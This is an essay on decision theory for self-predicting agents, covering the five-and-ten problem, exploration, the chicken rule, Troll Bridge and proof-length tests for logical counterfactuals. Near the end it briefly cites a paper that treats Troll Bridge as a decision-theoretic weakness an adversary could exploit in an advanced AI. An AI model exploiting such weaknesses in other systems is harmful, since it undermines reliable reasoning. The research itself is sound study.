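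One commenter suggests that nonrealists instead use conditional probabilities and treat them as basic, as Hájek does, so that they are defined even when the condition has probability zero. The engineer can then believe that Agent gets 10 given that it takes the 10. But if there are no facts about untaken actions, an agent that expects 0 from taking the 10 isn't wrong about any fact. We could call its expectation unreasonable, given Universe's code, but we would then need a standard for reasonable expectations about actions that nobody takes.

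### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Some philosophers think a deliberating agent is always ignorant of its choice in the way that nonrealists need. Isaac Levi's slogan for this is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions:

- **Weak thesis:** an agent that is choosing does not give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1.
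- **Strong thesis:** an agent that is choosing does not give its options any probabilities at all.

Levi also holds that once an agent is certain it won't take an action, that action is no longer an option. If that is right, the agent never has to value an action it believes is impossible, because it stops considering the action as soon as it forms that belief.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, amends the weak thesis to require only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility, because something can have probability 0 without being ruled out. For example, in an endless series of fair tosses, the share of heads could fail to settle at one half, even though the probability of that is 0. An option could therefore meet Levi's requirement and still have probability 0, which would leave its conditional value undefined. Avoiding that problem requires the strong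 thesis.

Levi uses bets to argue for the strong thesis. Suppose an agent is choosing between the 5 and the 10, and someone offers it a bet that costs 0.90 and pays 1 if the agent takes the 10. The agent now has four options, since it can take either amount with or without the bet.

| | Takes the 10 | Takes the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the bet | 10 + 1 − 0.90 = 10.10 | 5 − 0.90 = 4.10 |
| Refuses the bet | 10 | 5 |

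Accepting the bet and taking the 10 is best at any price below 1. If the price an agent will pay measures the agent's probability, the agent is certain that it will take the 10. On Levi's view, the 5 is then no longer an option. The same argument removes every irrational option from every decision, so the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has probabilities for its options.

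Rabinowicz replies that the agent is willing to accept the bet together with the 10, but not necessarily the bet by itself. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if there is any doubt about the swerve. Levi answers that such doubt cannot arise, because the agent controls both the bet and the action. An agent that didn't control the action would not be deliberating about it.

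Wolfgang Spohn has a related argument, which Rabinowicz reconstructs with numbers. Suppose action A is worth 4 less than action B. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 gains the agent 5, so the agent should accept it and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds, but its gain of 2 is too small. Whether the agent accepts therefore depends on the size of the gain, not the odds, so its bets don't reveal a probability.

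Rabinowicz grants that ordinary bets can't measure these probabilities, but thinks this is a fault in the measuring method. In principle, they could be measured by having the agent agree to either buy or sell a bet at a fixed price, with no idea which it will have to do, and judge the agreement by its worst case. If the bet pays 10 and the agent's probability for the action is 0.7, a price of 7 makes buying and selling both worth 0. At a price of 6, buying is worth 1 but selling is worth −1, so the agent refuses. It accepts only the price that matches its probability. Rabinowicz admits that an agent rarely has no idea which side of the bet it will get.

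Spohn's simpler argument is that probabilities for one's own actions have no use, since people choose the action they like best however probable it is. Rabinowicz suggests some uses, such as letting an agent spend less time on options it is unlikely to choose. Probabilities can also explain why people waver in cases like Death in Damascus. The more someone leans towards staying in Damascus, the more likely it is that Death will be there, which makes Aleppo look better. Leaning towards Aleppo has the opposite effect.

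Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also rejects the thesis. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, discuss one of his cases, in which you think in the afternoon that you are 50 per cent likely to choose red wine with dinner. Under the strong thesis, that probability vanishes when you start deliberating and a new one appears when you finish, though the usual rules for revising beliefs allow neither change. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are normal. If Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it and is now thinking about new evidence, it would be misleading to say she is 75 per cent sure. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it.

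Much of this dispute is about whether to call an intention a belief. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) conclude that Levi and James Joyce differ over this but agree about how deliberation works. Joyce thinks a deliberating agent must have beliefs about what it will decide, but he regards these beliefs as self-fulfilling and part of forming an intention. He allows the agent to ignore any earlier evidence about what it is likely to do, and he calls it a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should".

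That fallacy resembles the error in the nine-line argument for taking the 5, where a proof that Agent takes the 5 would give Agent a reason to take it. But nothing in the debate guarantees that a program will avoid the fallacy. A program that can trace its own code may find out what it will do, whether or not it should. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that full information about a free agent and its situation may not always be enough to predict its action, even if the agent decides without randomness. This is plausible for an agent that hears the forecast and does the opposite, as an agent with the chicken rule would, but Agent in the five-and-ten problem does not work this way.

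Rabinowicz describes a weaker form of the thesis that a programmer could build into an agent. The part of the agent that makes predictions may forecast its choice, but the part that chooses has no access to the forecast. The choosing part can still use the probability of each consequence given each action, as long as these probabilities aren't calculated by dividing by the probability of the action.

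The programmer would also have to hide anything from which the agent could calculate the forecast of its own choice. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks the million is 99 per cent likely to be there if it takes one box and 1 per cent likely if it takes both. If it also thinks the million is 60 per cent likely overall, then its probability of taking one box must be (0.60 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01), or about 0.60. So while it deliberates, an agent that must not forecast its choice can't have an opinion about whether the million is in the box. Levi accepts consequences like this and concludes that the usual version of Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, but that is little help to a program that does face a predictor.

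### Keeping every action possible

An agent that can't avoid predicting itself could still make sure that it never rules an action out. The usual method is exploration. Suppose Agent has settled on the 5, but one time in a hundred it tosses a coin and takes whichever note the coin selects. It then takes the 10 with probability 0.005, and the conditional value of the 10 is

(0.005 × 10) / 0.005 = 10

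Without exploration, this would be 0/0. Over 1,000 rounds, Agent would take the $10 about five times, so it could not keep believing that the $10 pays nothing. Once Agent switches to the $10, exploration costs it an average of 0.005 × $5 = $0.025 a round.

In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a commenter proposes a way to get this benefit without random actions. The agent supposes, only in its proofs, that there is a small probability p that a program that acts at random has replaced it, and considers what happens as p approaches zero. Slepnev objects that the proposal works only if every copy of the agent uses the same randomness, which is unrealistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

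Newcomb's problem shows how much this matters. In this example, the predictor runs its own copy of the agent, p is 0.01, and a random program takes one box half the time.

| What the agent otherwise does | Randomness | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes both boxes | separate for each copy | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| takes one box | separate for each copy | 995,000 | 996,000 |
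| either | shared by both copies | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

When the randomness is separate, an agent that takes one box by accident learns nothing about what its copy did. Taking both boxes then looks better by exactly 1,000, as it does in causal decision theory, and making p smaller doesn't change that. When the randomness is shared, the agent takes one box. The commenter answers that nobody has to carry out the replacement, so we can define it however we like. But replacing all the copies together requires finding them all first, and another comment in the same discussion points out that anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem. Soares and Fallenstein ran into the same difficulty when they tried to draw FDT's graph.

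Random actions can also be poor evidence about deliberate ones, even when there are no copies. Schwarz imagines that someone will reward you for closing your eyes unintentionally and punish you for closing them on purpose. You sensibly decide to keep them open. If you do close them, it will probably be by accident, so closing your eyes looks attractive. Let the reward be 100 and the punishment −100, and let the probabilities of closing your eyes by accident and on purpose be 0.001 and 0.00001. The conditional value of closing your eyes is then

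(0.001 × 100 − 0.00001 × 100) / 0.00101 ≈ 98

though you would get −100 if you acted on it.

Schwarz uses the case to argue that "closing your eyes" is too broad a description of the option. An exploring agent could use the narrower option "closing my eyes on purpose", but exploration produces only random closings. If the agent is certain that it won't close its eyes on purpose, the narrower option still has probability zero and no defined value. Exploration therefore gives the right values only where random and deliberate actions have the same consequences, as they do in the five-and-ten problem. It fails in Troll Bridge, where the exploratory crossings are the ones that end badly.

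### Forgetting the choice before comparing options

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Leong, 2019) proposes that the agent set aside what it knows about its choice, instead of adding randomness. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the 5 with some probability p and the 10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0. Every value of p describes a possible agent, so the agent considers no impossible situations and can value the 5 without ever taking it.

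Sometimes the agent must forget more than its choice. One example is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, which fills the box only if the agent would take that box alone. An agent that sees that the box is full can infer that it takes one box, so only one action is consistent with what it sees. Leong has the agent forget that the box is full as well, which leaves two consistent cases. Taking one box is better, because an agent that does so finds a full box and gets 1,000,000, while an agent that takes both finds an empty one and gets 1,000.

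Leong notes that the predictor has to work out what an agent that takes both boxes would do if it saw a full box, even though no such agent can ever see one. Leong proposes that the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input describing this situation. The impossible situation is then only data given to a program, and nobody has to assign it a value.

Later choices cause another complication. Suppose that agents that take one box can then choose between 1,000 and 2,000, and those that take both can choose between 0 and 10 million. An agent that has forgotten that it maximizes its payoff can't tell how much either first choice will bring. Leong compares whole policies instead. Taking one box and then the 2,000 brings 1,002,000, while taking both and then the 10 million brings 10,001,000.

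Leong's rule is to forget enough to leave consistent situations, but there is usually more than one way to do that. A program that has proved it takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem can infer that the opaque box is full. One-boxers would have it forget that the box is full and keep its belief that the predictor is perfect, but two-boxers could have it do the reverse. Under the two-boxers' choice, both situations are consistent, and taking one box is worth 1,000,000 while taking both is worth 1,001,000. Leong regards the scheme as informal and leaves to future work general techniques for choosing what to forget.

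### Agents that learn to predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of learning centered on agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Each hypothesis such an agent considers describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent starts out uncertain about itself too.

These self-predictions have the kind of use that Spohn could not find. An agent that considers universes containing similar agents can treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. The agent does not need to read the copy's code or share a source of randomness with it. The theory gives more weight to simpler universes, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one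 with two different agents, so the agent is inclined to expect such similarities from the start.

Under the theory, untaken actions also remain possible, at least at first, because the agent considers universes in which it takes them. As the agent learns what it usually does, those universes become less probable, and what it expects from an unusual action depends increasingly on the remaining universes in which it takes that action. The commenter on Taylor's post raised the same worry about agents with different code.

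Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth and it comes close to acting optimally given its beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions it doesn't take. An agent that always takes the 5 because it believes the 10 would pay nothing predicts everything it sees correctly and makes the best choice given its beliefs.

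## Whether acting on impossibility corrupts the agent's expectations

An agent can be wrong forever about an action it never takes. The chicken rule protects proof-based agents from one source of such errors, but the rule is part of the agent's code, so the agent's theory includes it. When the agent works out what would happen if it took an action, it may be considering a case in which the rule made it take that action. In some problems the agent considers only this case, which is unusually bad.

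### An action that is bad only if the agent provably rejects it

Benja Fallenstein found such a problem by altering the five-and-ten problem. Action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $0 if PA proves that the agent does not take it, and $10 otherwise.

The exception makes no difference to an agent that takes action 1, because a sound theory never proves that an agent rejects the action it takes. A program that takes action 1 without any reasoning gets 10. The agent that searches from the best outcome down implicitly follows the chicken rule, takes action 2 and gets 5.

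The reason is that PA has more than one model, meaning more than one mathematical structure in which its axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but others contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, "PA proves a contradiction" must be true in some models. In those models, an extra number fits the arithmetical definition of a proof of a contradiction, but it does not encode a real proof. A sentence can therefore count as "provable" in such a model even though PA does not prove it.

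If PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets u", then the agent gets u in every model where it takes action 1. These models are in effect the agent's impossible worlds. The chicken rule guarantees that such models exist, because it makes the agent take action 1 in any model where it is "provable" that the agent rejects it. But in those models the exception also applies, and action 1 yields 0. Fallenstein proves that the agent takes action 1 only in these models.

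Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not". Suppose X is provable. PA then proves that action 1 pays 0. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA easily proves that action 2 pays 5, so the search never gets below 5, and the agent must have found a proof that action 1 pays 10 or 5. PA therefore proves two different payoffs for action 1, so it proves that the agent does not take action 1. This shows that if X is provable, X is true, so X is provable by Löb's theorem. The agent therefore values action 1 at 0 and takes action 2.

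Benson-Tilsen's guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that PA proves the true payoff of every action, and PA cannot prove that action 1's payoff is 10. The proofs also give no sign that anything is wrong, since PA proves exactly one payoff for each action here. If a problem instead rewarded action 1 when PA is consistent and action 2 when PA is inconsistent, PA would prove no payoff for either action, and we could tell that the agent was guessing.

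The agent succeeds if its theory also includes the axiom "PA is consistent" and the exception still depends on PA alone. If the agent acted on a proof that action 1 yields 10, PA could prove that this proof exists and therefore that the agent takes action 1. If PA also proved that the agent does not take it, PA would be inconsistent, which the new axiom rules out. The agent can therefore prove that action 1 yields 10, and it takes that action. But it fails again if the exception depends on the stronger theory instead.

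### A bridge that is safe if arithmetic is consistent

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which includes results by Sam Eisenstat, presents a similar problem as a story. An agent wants to cross a river by a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade across, which is safe but less pleasant. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge only if Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent.

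| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses the bridge | 10 | −10 |
| Agent does not cross | 0 | 0 |

Nearly everyone believes PA is consistent, so they would expect a payoff of 10 from crossing. The agent searches for proofs from the highest payoff down, trying "cross" first at each payoff, and does not cross if it finds no proofs. PA can prove the following about this agent.

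1. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Not crossing provably pays 0, so the agent must have found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0.
4. PA then proves two payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
5. By explosion, PA also proves that crossing pays 10. It can verify that this proof exists and that the agent crosses if there is such a proof, so it proves that the agent crosses.
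6. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing pays −10.

Demski's version makes the two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. The order above avoids this problem.

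Demski objects that the agent has a proof that the bridge would explode if the agent crossed, when it ought to be unsure what would happen. He does not object to the agent's refusal to cross, since a proof-based agent acts only on what it can prove, and it cannot prove that the bridge is safe if the bridge's safety depends on PA being consistent.

The commenter who pointed out the invalid step had first objected that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no proof, because crossing then no longer shows that the agent found one. Demski replied that an agent's good sense should not depend on its default action, and that the troll could also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. Demski expected the proof to work again with that change but had not checked the details.

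### Giving up 10 to avoid losing a millionth

An agent that uses probabilities should be able to accept a small risk for a large gain. Demski's second agent decides as follows:

1. If it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses.
2. If it gives not crossing a probability of 0, it does not cross.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and does not cross if they are equal.

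Steps 1 and 2 are a chicken rule for probabilities. The agent gives probability 1 to everything its theory proves and 0 to everything its theory refutes. The troll now blows up the bridge only if step 1 makes the agent cross, which never happens if the theory is consistent.

Suppose the theory proves that crossing yields a utility of −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Step 3 cannot have made it cross, because the expected utility would be −10 for crossing and 0 for not crossing. Step 1 must have made it cross, so the bridge explodes and the utility is −10. The theory can therefore prove that if it proves crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent does not cross.

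By comparison, an agent that is merely unsure of its own logic assigns some probability q to the bridge exploding if it crosses. If L is the loss from an explosion, crossing is worth 10(1 − q) − Lq. The table uses q = 0.01.

| Loss if the bridge explodes | Value of crossing to the unsure agent | Value of crossing to Demski's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | −10 |
| 1 | 9.89 | −1 |
| 0.000001 | about 9.9 | −0.000001 |

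The proof requires only that an explosion is worse than not crossing, so Demski's agent refuses to cross in every row. In the last row, the unsure agent would cross even if it thought an explosion was 99 per cent likely, because crossing would still be worth about 0.1. Demski considers the first agent's refusal understandable but the refusal in the last row an outright mistake. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) also emphasizes that the agent refuses whatever its prior beliefs.

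In the comments, a reader argued that an agent with a 99 per cent chance of crossing safely does not need a proof before it crosses. Demski answered that the agent would still believe a proof if it found one, and that the proof would turn its 1 per cent doubt into certainty. The reader later raised a better objection, that an agent with a limited search might never find the proof, and that Löb's theorem might not hold for "provable by my limited search". Demski replied using Critch's version of the theorem for limited searches, but conceded that this needs extra assumptions because a limited search might not find the right proof.

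### Agents that explore and learn

Demski argues that exploration, where the agent crosses now and then to see whether the bridge holds, is closely related to the chicken rule, and connects the two through a series of small changes. An agent might take an action if it proves that it won't, if the action has probability 0, or if the action's probability is below some small number ε. It might also take the action at random with probability ε. In each case, it acts for some reason other than the action being a good idea, so a troll that punishes dumb reasons should blow up the bridge during exploratory crossings too, and the agent would not see it hold.

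Suppose an agent explores in 1 per cent of rounds, and in those rounds it tosses a coin to decide whether to cross. What it learns depends on what it does in the other rounds.

| When not exploring, the agent | Average payoff when it crosses |
|---|---|
| crosses | (0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 10) / 0.995 ≈ 9.9 |
| does not cross | −10 |

An agent that learns only from rewards will keep crossing if it starts with high enough expectations, and otherwise may never learn to cross, so either habit confirms itself. Demski does not count this as a true case of Troll Bridge, because the outcome depends on the agent's starting beliefs. It is also reasonable for an agent to avoid the bridge if every attempt to cross has injured it.

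An agent that learns from experience but also believes proofs cannot avoid the problem this way. Suppose it can prove that crossing yields −10 in some round, and it crosses in that round anyway. It must be either exploring or following the chicken rule, and the bridge explodes in both cases. Löb's theorem therefore applies again, regardless of how many safe crossings the agent has recorded.

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) makes a similar claim about logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 if a statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Over time, the market learns to trust proofs. Demski sketches an argument that an agent of this kind ends up refusing to cross even if it starts with accurate beliefs about the bridge. The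 agent might cross for many rounds, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop. Letting an early stage of the market choose the agent's policy only delays this, because the early stage also gets more computing time as the rounds go on.

That argument was only a sketch, and a reply, *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), checks it against the details of the market. The payoffs are the same as in *Musings on Exploration*, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying put and 0 for an explosion. *Passing Troll Bridge* concludes that the standard logical inductor probably does end up refusing to cross. A trader that bets on a proved statement cannot lose, so the market does not limit how much it can bet. If a proof appeared that crossing fails, one huge bet on it would overwhelm any trader that favoured crossing, and the agent would refuse. A Löbian argument needs this link from proof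 to behaviour.

The reply breaks this link by limiting how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once. It also adds a rich "enforcer" trader, which starts buying shares in a safe crossing when their price falls below 0.51 and will spend everything it has to keep the price at or above 0.505. Since staying put is worth 0.5, the agent would cross even if a proof of disaster appeared, so the Löbian argument fails.

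This result depends on a conjecture that the enforcer will not run out of money, and on news of explosions arriving no faster than news of safe crossings. *Passing Troll Bridge* calls the solution "horribly hacky". The programmer has also chosen the answer in advance by making the enforcer rich. The result still suggests that an agent can learn to trust proofs without refusing to cross, provided that its trust has limits.

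### Short proofs as a sign of real consequences

If PA can prove misleading claims about impossible actions, an agent needs some way to recognize the claims that describe real consequences. At a MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length might provide one:

*If the shortest proof of "if A, then B" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if A, then not B", then B is a genuine consequence of A.*

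In the five-and-ten problem, suppose Agent takes the 10. "If Agent takes the 5, it gets 5" has a short proof from Universe's code. To prove "If Agent takes the 5, it does not get 5", we would first have to prove that Agent does not take the 5, which normally requires a much longer proof. The conjecture therefore assigns taking the 5 a value of 5, as non-vacuists want, without anyone having to judge which impossible worlds are closest.

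Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false, but they could not find a good counterexample and nicknamed it the "Trolljecture". Garrabrant deliberately left it informal. A precise version would have needed a definition of "genuine consequence", and such a definition would already have solved many of the open problems.

Eisenstat's *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* then presented the earlier case, in which action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. PA has a fairly short proof that action 1 pays 0 and no proof that it pays 10. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. Eisenstat allows that we might be unsure what action 1 would pay, but finds it strange that a test of real consequences would give the less plausible answer with certainty.

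The counterexample still works when both proofs exist. If the agent searches only proofs of up to n characters, PA can prove that action 1 pays 10 by tracing the whole search and showing that the agent takes action 2. Any proof that action 1 pays 10 must be longer than n characters, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 pays 0 grows only with the logarithm of n, so for large n that proof is much shorter.

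Eisenstat calls the reasoning in the short proof "causally backwards". It goes from the supposition that the agent takes action 1 to the conclusion that the agent's proof search succeeded, and from there to conclusions about PA. But the search causes the action, and we normally consider an action's effects while holding its causes fixed. In Pearl's graphs, cutting the arrows into the action prevents this backward inference. Eisenstat notes that logic has no good equivalent yet.

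*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by choosing what to hold fixed. It starts from the inconsistent assumptions that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1, then compares how long a proof each payoff needs. The method favours a payoff of 10 because it follows in a few lines from the universe's code, while a payoff of 0 needs a longer argument that uses Gödel's second theorem. The method's scores are less decisive when a short proof shows that the assumptions contradict each other, so we can reason more confidently about Fermat's Last Theorem being false, which takes a long proof to refute, than about an obvious contradiction.

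According to an update to the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof lengths into a variant of logical induction, which meant replacing ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of valuation. Troll Bridge was originally aimed at proof-length tests, which Demski regards as generalized chicken rules.

### Whether refusing is sane

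Some readers think the proof-based agent reasons correctly. One commenter paraphrases its argument: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that my own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will explode. On this reading, −10 is the correct value for crossing, and the agent is right to accept 0 by not crossing.

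Another commenter replies that this reasoning is correct for an observer but not for the agent. An engineer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because an agent of that design would cross only if it were broken. The agent should consider only what its crossing would cause.

Demski compares Troll Bridge to a case where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistent logic would cause both the crossing and the explosion. Proof-based and evidential agents make the same mistake because both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows.

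Demski also gives an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger will force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, and so decides against the move. The player has treated the imagined move as evidence of lacking the skill to follow it up.

A commenter defended the player, arguing that someone who often makes mistakes, and has only some evidence that the move works, has good reason to distrust moves that bad players like. Demski accepted this but still objected to the circular reasoning of judging a move bad only because the player would have to be bad to make it. The proof-based agent may not be reasoning in a circle, since it has an independent reason to stay off any bridge it cannot prove safe. Demski's probabilistic agent lacks that reason, because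 it could cross as a calculated risk. Its only reason to expect an explosion is a proof that works because the agent would believe it.

### Whether crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent

In the simplest version, the agent behaves as if it could make PA inconsistent by walking across a bridge. One commenter imagined the agent defending itself by arguing that, because it uses PA, it cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent, and so cannot rule out any absurdity, even a ball that both stops and keeps rolling. If its code implied that it would not cross and it crossed anyway, that would be an absurdity of the same kind, and PA would be inconsistent. Demski replies that PA does prove that a ball cannot both stop and keep rolling, so the agent is certain that the world is consistent even though it cannot prove that PA is.

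If the agent has no control over whether PA is consistent, it should hold PA's consistency fixed when it values crossing. An agent that gives probability p to PA being consistent would value crossing at 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, and would cross if p is above 0.5. Causal agents can avoid the problem this way. An FDT agent can too, if its graph has no arrow from its decision function to PA's consistency. But it needs an arrow from that function to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, and it has no general method for deciding which arrows to draw.

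In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski looks for a solution that keeps most of evidential decision theory. Demski argues that a bookmaker can exploit any agent that values an action differently from the action's conditional expected utility. Avoiding this seems to require using the conditional expected utility, which leads the agent to refuse. Demski proposes calculating the action's value separately from its conditional expected utility, so that the two agree in every real situation but may differ under a supposition.

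Suppose an agent's conditional value of crossing and the value it acts on both start at 10. To see whether a Löbian argument works, imagine that the agent can prove that crossing pays −10. Its conditional value drops to −10, but the value it acts on can stay at 10. It would then still cross because it expected to gain, so the troll would not blow up the bridge. Since the imagined proof no longer leads to an explosion, Löb's theorem does not apply. No such proof exists, so the conditional value stays at 10 and the bookmaker has no opportunity to exploit the agent.

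Demski had not built an agent that works this way. A programmer could install the value of 10, but could just as easily install −10, and an agent that never crossed would not discover the mistake. Demski wants the agent to learn the right value instead, and shows why this is difficult using a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one.

Suppose the agent starts out believing that its choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes. It takes one box as an experiment and gets $10. It could conclude that taking one box brings the $10, or that the box happened to be full and taking both would have brought $11. It cannot test the second conclusion, because it only sees the result of the action it took. Demski suspects that the mistaken belief could last forever.

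One possible remedy is to use bets that return the stake if the agent does not take a given action, so that nothing is won or lost on beliefs about untaken actions. These bets would have to be unaffected by proofs like the one about the bridge. Demski thinks the bets would probably also need the chicken rule, since they give no usable value for an action that has no chance of happening.

### Whether the problem is fair

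Anyone can design a problem that a particular agent is bound to fail. Fallenstein calls a problem "evil" if it compares the player's action with that of some fixed agent and punishes the player when the two actions match. The fixed agent always loses at its own evil problem, although a trivial program that takes the other action wins. The fixed agent has still made no mistake, because if its code had produced the other action, the two actions would still have matched.

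Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem is different, because the agent seems to have had a better action available. The simplest version of Troll Bridge is also different. Its payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and whether PA is consistent, not on how the agent decides. It is therefore fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, under which a fair problem doesn't reward agents for how they decide.

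The other versions are more doubtful because their troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing. Demski suggests two tests for such a troll. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs are, and there must still be a sense in which it could simply cross safely. A troll that blew up the bridge under anyone without a history of safe crossings would fail the second test, because nobody could begin such a history.

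One commenter tried to extend the problem to nearly every decision theory, with a troll that punishes anyone who crosses when crossing is provably bad. Demski objects that this punishes agents for not following proofs, so the right answer is not to cross. Demski would instead tailor the troll to the theory being tested, so that it punishes agents who cross for a reason the theory's own supporters would consider bad. Some supporters of proof-based agents reject even the simplest version as unfair, because they think the agent can reasonably treat PA's consistency as depending on its action.

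If the problem were unfair, it would give us no reason to change the value of an impossible action. That defence is plausible for exploring agents, which do suffer explosions, but weaker for Demski's probabilistic agent. If that agent's theory is consistent, step 1 never makes it cross and the troll never acts, so it loses the 10 entirely through its own reasoning.

Fairness also matters less to someone worried about hostile opponents. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* treats Troll Bridge as a weakness an adversary could exploit in an advanced AI system. Demski does not rank such attacks among the main dangers, and values the problem mainly as a simple test of theories about what would happen if an agent acted differently.

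### Whether the chicken rule must go

All of Demski's examples rely on some version of the chicken rule. Demski still considers it too drastic to drop the rule without a replacement, because it blocks ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls.

Simply reversing the rule makes the agent refuse to cross in Troll Bridge. Suppose the probabilistic agent gives an action the lowest value when its probability is 0, and so does not take it. If the agent's theory proved "If the agent crosses, it gets −10", the agent would not cross, and the sentence would be true for that reason. By Löb's theorem, the theory does prove this sentence, so the agent refuses to cross, and the argument does not depend on the troll.

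| Value the agent gives to crossing | If its theory proved that crossing pays −10 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| the highest, if crossing has probability 0 | it would cross only because of the rule, and the bridge would explode | refuses |
| the lowest, if crossing has probability 0 | it would not cross, so the claim would be trivially true | refuses |
| 10, even after such a proof | it would cross because it expected to gain, and the bridge would hold | crosses |

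Neither extreme value works here, because both take effect only after the agent has accepted what its theory proves about crossing. To get across, the agent needs a value for crossing that such a proof cannot change. The view that impossible actions have consequences of their own could justify such a value, if its defenders can explain how the agent would find the value.

Other proposals try to keep the agent from finding or believing the proof. A commenter on Troll Bridge suggests that the agent should note that it is usually reasonable, decide to cross, and stop thinking. Demski replies that the agent would need a way to know when to stop. The Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, before its beliefs have had time to become reliable.

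The commenter then proposes letting the agent erase a harmful line of thought and return to its earlier beliefs. Demski answers with an example in which a predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has at some point realized this. An agent that realizes it and then erases the thought no longer knows which action to take, and the predictor punishes it anyway.

A more radical option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, because they satisfy conditions corresponding to the three facts about provability that Löb's proof uses. The paper offers two logics that avoid Löb's theorem and still give a defensible account of humanlike knowledge and belief. But provability in PA satisfies all three conditions whatever logic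 of belief the agent adopts, so an agent that acted on every PA proof it found would still refuse to cross.
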